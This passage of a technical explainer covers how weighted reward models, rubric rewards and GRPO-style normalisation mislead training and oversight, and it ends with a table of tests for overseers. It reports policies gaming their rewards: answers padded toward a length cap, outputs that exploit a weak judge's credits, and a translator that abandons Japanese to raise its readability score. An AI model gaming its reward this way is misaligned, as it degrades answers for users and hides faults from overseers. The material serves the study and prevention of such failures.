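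After this change, 85% of the prompts that each expert handled most belonged to a single subject area, such as cooking or fiction, compared with 61% before. Accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, and on a larger dataset from 84.8% to 83.8%. The experts were also easier to recombine. With 50 examples of an unfamiliar preference, adjusting the router raised accuracy by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while ArmoRM gained 0.6 points to reach 42.9%.

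The experts' descriptions differ in kind from ArmoRM's labels. From one that reads "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem", an overseer learns when the expert has influence, but not which answers it prefers. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes each expert using the pairs of answers where its weight multiplied by the difference between its two scores is largest. The same product gives a feature's contribution in an ordinary linear reward. On pairs chosen this way, the expert agreed with the whole model 93% of the time, compared with 78% on pairs chosen by weight alone. Some of that improvement is automatic, since these are the pairs where the expert contributed most to the difference in total score. Removing the expert changed which answer scored higher in about 8% of the pairs under either method.

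Rubrics instead use criteria written in words. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of criteria and weights, and a judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls the standard choice. For the question about two medicines, a rubric might give 5 points for a correct maximum dose and 1 for a clear layout. Anyone can read the rubric, but its weights still need as much care. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example with equal weights in which a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than "Paris" because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

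When the judge gives graded scores, a rubric's effective weights also differ somewhat from its stated ones. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a criterion's effective weight is its stated weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. With one judge model, this gap averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. If two criteria had equal stated weights but gaps one standard deviation above and below that average, their effective weights would differ by a factor of 2.5.

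Rescaling every criterion to the same gap between good and bad answers makes the stated weights reflect each criterion's actual influence, but it can make the reward worse. When Fan and colleagues rescaled the criteria this way, using the true labels, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. They attribute this partly to noise. If the judge barely separates good answers from bad ones on a criterion, stretching its scores to a common range also enlarges the errors.

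### What an overseer can still read

With calibrated features, an overseer reads one short list of weights that applies in every context, but the feature scores become harder to interpret. Although no one can read a formula off the network that turns distance and heat into a score, each network adjusts only one named feature, so an overseer can plot its output. Participants in the robot study did this by dragging a slider for the context and watching the scores change around the arm. This kind of plot can miss a dependence on something the slider leaves fixed, such as a spatula in the robot's hand.

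With a gate, the weights change from prompt to prompt, so there is no single list of them to publish. Each score keeps the same definition throughout, provided the outputs measure what their labels name, which is doubtful for ArmoRM. Accuracy may outweigh politeness for one prompt but not for another, and an average weight can be wrong for every prompt. If a feature's weight is 8 for one prompt and 0 for another, the average of 4 is wrong for both. For this reason, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, keeps ArmoRM's nineteen outputs separate when it analyses individual attributes. An overseer could instead report the weights for a fixed set of prompts, grouped by type, along with how much they vary within each group.

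Correcting a mistake is also harder with a gate. Its weights must sum to 1, so doubling one means shrinking the others by a factor that differs from prompt to prompt.

A designer who is unsure which remedy fits can split the comparisons by context and learn separate weights for each. In the stove example, the weight on distance would be 8 in the hot kitchen and 0 in the cold one, while the other weight would be 2 in both. Only the weight on distance changes, which suggests that the distance score needs correcting. If every weight had changed by the same factor, the more likely cause would be that people chose more consistently in one kitchen. If several weights had changed by different factors, people may want different things in the two settings, and a single list of weights would hide that.

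## How poor calibration misleads training and oversight

A single list of weights can mislead even when context makes no difference. Suppose an overseer sees the invented assistant's weights on a common range, 3.0 for accuracy and 1.6 for length, and concludes that accuracy outweighs length. An answer that is one point more accurate than its rival but 250 words shorter gains 0.3 for accuracy and loses 0.5 for length. Its total reward is 0.2 lower than its rival's, and the model predicts that only 45% of raters would choose it.

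Both weights are correct, but accuracy's weight of 3.0 is for the full ten-point scale, and accuracy scores in the dataset only run from 6 to 9. Accuracy can therefore add at most 0.9 to the reward gap between two answers in the dataset, while length can add its full weight of 1.6. An overseer who sees the weights without the ranges would have no reason to look for padding.

### Edits that do too little or too much

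The same misreading spoils attempts to correct the reward. Suppose the overseer wants accuracy to count three times as much as length and raises its weight from 3.0 to 4.8. One accuracy point now adds 0.48 to the reward, as much as 240 words do. The more accurate answer in the example still loses by 0.02.

An edit can also have a much larger effect than the overseer intended. On the standardised scale, refusal has a weight of 0.17 and length 0.40, so refusals seem to count for little. If the overseer raises refusal to 0.40 to match length, the raw penalty for a refusal goes from 1.2 to about 2.9, because the standard deviation of refusal is only 0.14. One refusal then lowers the reward as much as losing 9.5 accuracy points. An assistant trained on this reward would score higher by giving a completely wrong dose than by declining with an otherwise accurate answer.

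In training, the effect of editing a weight also depends on how easily the policy can earn each part of the reward. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on maths problems, with one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). Lowering the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of answers over the limit by at most 1.3 percentage points on AIME, an American maths competition. The share clearly rose only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

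Simple arithmetic suggests why. If w is the weight on length, writing a short answer pays whenever it lowers the chance of being correct by less than w. With a weight of 0.5, the policy should sacrifice up to 50 percentage points of accuracy on a problem to stay within the limit. Few problems would cost it that much, so lowering the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 changes little. (This ignores the way training rescales rewards, which comes up below.)

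Liu and colleagues got better results by giving the length point only to correct answers. With their own training method, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of answers over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long answers, as an overseer would expect. One term depends on both length and correctness, so the reward is no longer a sum of separate features, but it is still easy to read.

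### Scores outside the calibrated range

Raters judged answers of 50 to 850 words. If longer answers receive higher rewards, training can push the policy past 850 words.

| Answer | Accuracy adds | Length adds | Reward | Reward with length capped at 850 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 9, 400 words | 2.7 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Accuracy 2, 3,000 words | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.3 |

Without a cap, the model predicts that 96% of raters would choose 3,000 words of mostly false claims. No rater saw such an answer, so the prediction comes from extending a straight line far past the data.

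If the length feature counts at most 850 words, the accurate answer ranks first again. But the cap doesn't change how length trades off against accuracy below 850 words, so padding the accurate answer from 400 to 850 words still adds 0.9 to its reward, as much as three accuracy points. The policy's answers will probably lengthen to the cap and stay there.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a cap of this kind in *What to Edit Next*, which trains a model to suggest further edits to a user's picture in Alibaba's Qwen App. Their length score is 1 for suggestions shorter than a lower limit, falls steadily to 0 at an upper limit, and stays at 0 above it. Both limits are higher for suggestions that name a particular object or region.

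### What a cap costs

Once a harmful feature reaches its cap, making a bad answer worse adds no penalty. If each invented medical fact lowers the reward by 0.5 and the penalty stops growing after three facts, any further invented facts add no penalty. The policy will add them if they raise some other score, such as one for completeness.

Liu and colleagues' length reward is a clear example of this weakness. An answer of 4,001 tokens loses the whole point, and the next few thousand tokens don't lower the score further. In one of their runs, the longest answers in each batch grew sharply after about 400 training steps, although the average length score stayed almost perfect.

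A cap also stops a feature from distinguishing between answers that reach it. If the policy writes eight answers to a prompt and all of them exceed 850 words, length adds 1.7 to each and no longer affects which one scores highest. This is harmless when nobody wants longer answers, but when the judge model gives all eight the maximum 10 for accuracy and some contain errors, training can't make them more accurate.

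For most features, a sensible compromise is to cap the reward a feature can add but leave its penalties uncapped. Serious faults may need a stronger penalty. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a confirmed violation cancels the credit for a correct final answer and for every desirable property, so the policy can't make up for it elsewhere. But this veto also caps the penalty, because an answer with one violation scores the same as an answer with five. And if the judge wrongly reports even one violation, a good answer loses its reward.

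### Rubric rewards and who sets their weights

Many of the weighted sums now used in training are rubrics. Each criterion in a rubric is a yes-or-no feature, so its weight is also its swing, which avoids much of the confusion about ranges. The weights can still be wrong. Fan and colleagues list rubrics whose designers assign the weights, and others whose weights come from preference data, correlations among the criteria, or adjustments during training.

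The reward is the share of points earned, so how much a criterion counts depends on the rubric's total points. A criterion worth 5 points controls 83% of the reward in a rubric with 6 points and 17% in one with 30. *Rubrics as Rewards* also describes a version without a formula, in which a judge model reads all the criteria, labeled by importance, and returns one number. This version requires no weight tuning, but people can't read the weights the judge applies.

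Adding up scores also lets an answer make up for a serious error by doing well on minor features. Suppose a correct dose is worth 5 points and six presentation features are worth 1 each. An answer with the wrong dose and perfect presentation scores 6, while a badly presented answer with the right dose scores 5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation. The standard formula it describes also clips the total to between 0 and 1, so once an answer has fallen to 0, breaking another prohibition doesn't lower its score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a formula that gives points for avoiding each fault instead. The total can't fall below 0, so it needs no clipping and every further fault still lowers the score.

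Fan and colleagues found uneven gaps between a judge's scores for good and bad answers, but these don't always harm rankings. The judge's scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the unevenness favoured the better answer, and 86.4% when it worked against that answer. Rescaling every criterion to an equal margin had worsened the rankings, so they instead limit how much any one criterion can add to the gap between two answers. They report better rankings with this method than with any alternative they tried. However, the limits are set from the typical high and low scores among the current answers to a prompt, so the same score can contribute different amounts in different groups of answers.

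### When a score stops meaning the same thing

Training can change what a score means without moving it outside its range. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini to judge which criteria each answer met. Every 25 steps, they showed the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met to three stronger judges from different companies.

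On medical questions, all three judges rejected 39% of the new credits, weighted by importance, at the first of these checks and 65% by the end of training. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. A "yes" from GPT-4o-mini was therefore much weaker evidence that an answer met a criterion at the end of training than at the start, although the rubric, its weights and the judge had not changed. Checking the judge on answers from the untrained policy would not have predicted this. The judge's most common error was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

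With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, between 15% and 28% of new credits were wrong by this measure, and the share showed no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

Better judging solved only part of the problem. Even with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while those without the rubric preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. All the evaluators were language models, so human evaluators might have disagreed. Still, the result is consistent with using a rubric made up mainly of things an answer should contain.

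### Normalising the total or each feature

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used training algorithm, has the policy write several answers to each prompt. It then turns each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. When the reward has several features, a designer can normalise the weighted total, or normalise each feature within the group of answers and then apply the weights. The second method, which Liu and colleagues call GDPO, ends with another normalisation across the whole batch.

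Their argument for normalising each score before adding them up uses an example in which two answers each receive two yes-or-no scores. If one answer passes one test and the other passes neither, normalising the total gives advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. The advantages are the same if the first answer passes both tests and the other still passes neither. Normalising each score first gives 0.71 and −0.71 in the first case and 1.41 and −1.41 in the second, so training reinforces an answer more strongly for passing both tests than for passing one.

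The method can reverse a ranking when features take many values. Suppose the invented assistant writes four answers of nearly equal length. The last column uses the standardised weights, 0.24 for accuracy and 0.40 for length. It leaves out the final step across the batch, which wouldn't change the order.

| Accuracy | Words | Reward | Advantage, total normalised | Advantage, each normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
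| 9 | 300 | 3.30 | 1.16 | −0.19 |
| 8 | 310 | 3.02 | 0.39 | −0.06 |
| 7 | 320 | 2.74 | −0.39 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 330 | 2.46 | −1.16 | 0.19 |

Normalising the total reward keeps the answers in the same order, but normalising each feature separately trains the policy to prefer the least accurate answer because it is 30 words longer. The designer obtained the weight of 0.40 from a dataset in which length had a standard deviation of 200 words, but the algorithm divides by this group's standard deviation of 13 words. One accuracy point now counts as much as 6 words of length, instead of 150.

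Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive the general rule that under GDPO, a feature's effective weight on each prompt is its stated weight divided by its standard deviation among the answers to that prompt. This hardly matters for yes-or-no features in groups of four answers, because the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58 whenever the answers differ. The risk is greatest for features such as word counts and graded scores.

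Normalising only the total can also fail when features lack a common range. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, give the example of two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5. By their formula, the advantage has a correlation of 0.20 with the first and 0.98 with the second, so the first has little effect on training. Normalising each reward separately makes both correlations 0.71.

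Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another, more variable, for readability. When they normalised the sum of the two scores, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One output in English scored 0.99 for readability. GPT-4o-mini preferred this model's translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the researchers normalised each score separately. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a similar problem, in which normalising the total let one of two rewards influence the updates about ten times as much as the other.

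Normalising raw scores separately is therefore a reasonable default when nobody has put them on a common range. Once a designer has fixed the ranges and fitted weights to human choices, separate normalisation undoes that work, so it is better to normalise the total.

The experiments that favour GDPO don't conflict with this, since Liu and colleagues gave their rewards equal weights by default instead of fitting them to preferences. In their tests on using software tools, GDPO raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. On AIME, another small model scored 29.8% before training with either method, 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. But GDPO cut the share of its answers that exceeded the length limit from 91.5% to 6.5%.

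A third option is to subtract the group average without dividing by anything, which would keep the designer's weights exactly. When Liu and colleagues tried this on the tool task, the policy never learned the required format. The uneven reward ranges, 6 points for correctness and only 1 for format, can't fully explain this failure, because ordinary GRPO had the same imbalance and reached 76.3%.

### Weights that change during training

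Normalising over a whole batch avoids the extreme swings of small groups, but the effective weights still change as the policy changes, as they do whenever software recalculates the scaling constants. Suppose the assistant settles into writing about 300 words, and the standard deviation of length falls from 200 to 50 while the spread of accuracy stays the same. One accuracy point then offsets fewer than 40 words, a quarter as many as before, even though the settings file still lists the weights as 0.24 and 0.40.

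Dividing a feature by its spread makes its effective weight very large as the spread approaches zero, though at exactly zero the feature drops out. When the spread is nearly zero, the remaining differences may be only noise in the judge's scores, which the division makes as large as real differences. *PersonalPlan* (2026) describes a simple safeguard that sets a feature's contribution to zero whenever its spread falls below a threshold.

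The same system leaves its penalty for serious faults out of this normalisation so that the penalty keeps its absolute size. This only partly works, because GRPO then normalises the final reward within each group of answers. A penalty applied equally to every answer in the group cancels out, and a penalty applied to only some of them is divided by the group's spread, along with the rest of the reward.

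Correlated features cause a further shift, because a sum counts whatever they share more than once. In Olaleye and colleagues' tests with four rewards, this overlap accounted for 57% of the variance of the unadjusted sum of batch-normalised scores. They tried to remove it by making the scores uncorrelated before adding them. With two rewards weighted 1.0 and 0.3, this adjustment makes the smaller weight negative once the correlation between the rewards exceeds 0.55. In a maths task where the two rewards were almost identical, the effective weights became 2.94 and −2.01. The second reward was for correct formatting, and its average fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, although an overseer reading its stated weight of 0.3 would have expected it to rise.

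Some designers change the weights on purpose. Zhang, Yu and colleagues raise the weights on length and diversity whenever the policy misses a target for them. The final weights therefore depend on how hard the targets were to reach as well as how much people care about them.

### Do style scores swamp quality scores?

If style scores vary more than quality scores, they can determine the outcome of comparisons that should depend on quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* that this happens in reward models that predict several attributes. They trained one to score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and tested it on pairs of responses from RM-Bench that share a style but differ in a key fact.

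The differences in complexity and verbosity should have been close to zero in every pair, but they were close to zero only on average and varied widely from pair to pair. The difference in complexity had a variance of 1.29, compared with 0.83 for helpfulness, which favoured the right answer by only 0.08 on average. Zhang, Liu and colleagues then trained the same network on ordinary comparisons as well. The variance for complexity fell to 0.11, and helpfulness favoured the right answer by 0.43 on average. The score on the whole of RM-Bench rose from 52.0 to 64.4 with Mistral 7B as the base model, but only from 51.8 to 54.1 with the smaller Gemma 2B.

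Their figures support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. In the same-style pairs that the first model got wrong, the three quality scores favoured the wrong answer by a combined 0.88, and the two style scores by 0.25. If all five have equal weights, most of the error came from the quality scores. In an easier set, where the better answer was also more detailed, the style scores favoured the right answer on balance in the pairs the model got wrong. Noisy style scores are a fault, but shrinking their weights would have fixed only a small part of this model's mistakes.

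A second experiment gives better evidence that training can favour style. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained a policy on a conventional single-number reward and tracked all five attributes. Complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. When they instead trained it on a single-number reward from the jointly trained network, all five rose. The attribute scores came from that same network, so an independent judge would have made the comparison more convincing.

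### Signs and tests

Each of these faults leaves a sign that an overseer can look for.

| Fault | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads weights without their ranges | The order of importance changes with the range | Recompute the order under other defensible ranges |
| An edit uses the wrong scale | Too few winners change, or the wrong ones | Rescore stored pairs before training |
| Scores leave the calibrated range | Raw scores pass the limits of the raters' data | Track the distribution of every raw score |
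| A cap hides violations | The capped score is flat while the raw quantity climbs | Track the maximum and the share of answers at the cap |
| Normalisation changes the weights | A feature's spread changes while its stated weight doesn't | Track each weight divided by the current spread |
| One feature swamps the rest | The total rises and falls with that feature | Remove one feature at a time and count changed winners |
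| A score loses its meaning, or a feature is missing | Reward rises while outside judgements stall or fall | Have people judge high-reward outputs |

The overseer can test a claim such as "accuracy matters most" by recomputing the order of the weights under different feature ranges. The claim is safe only if it holds under every range that someone could reasonably defend. A different test keeps the rescaled weights fixed and recalculates the ranges from newer answers. If the ranking of answers changes, the reward depends on which dataset supplied the ranges, and the designer should freeze the ranges.

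Scores need to be tracked at the extremes and within subgroups as well as on average, because an average can hide problems, as when a nearly perfect length score hid long answers. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) found leading reward models that favoured stereotypes about gender and professions but disfavoured those about race and religion. These biases cancelled out, so the overall bias score was near zero.

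An overseer can remove a feature by setting its weight to zero, then check which winners change. Of the two answers about medicines, A beats B by 2.8 to 2.5. A still wins after removing either accuracy or length alone. Without refusal, B wins by 3.7 to 2.8, so the refusal feature decided that comparison. The overseer shouldn't refit the other weights, because the weight on a related feature would change to make up for the missing one. For the same reason, the overseer should remove overlapping features, such as clarity and readability, together.

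In the last test, people compare high-reward answers with answers from the original model at several points in training, without seeing the scores or the list of features. This is the most expensive test in the table and the only one that can reveal a fault nobody has thought to measure. It also directly checks for overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising after true quality has stalled or begun to fall. Asking people only a general question about quality may not be enough. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained their system on users' clicks and four other rewards, experts rated its suggestions higher, but the share that didn't fit the picture, such as a proposal to edit an object that wasn't there, rose from 3.0% to 3.7%. None of the five rewards measured this fault. Adding one that did reduced the share to 0.9%.
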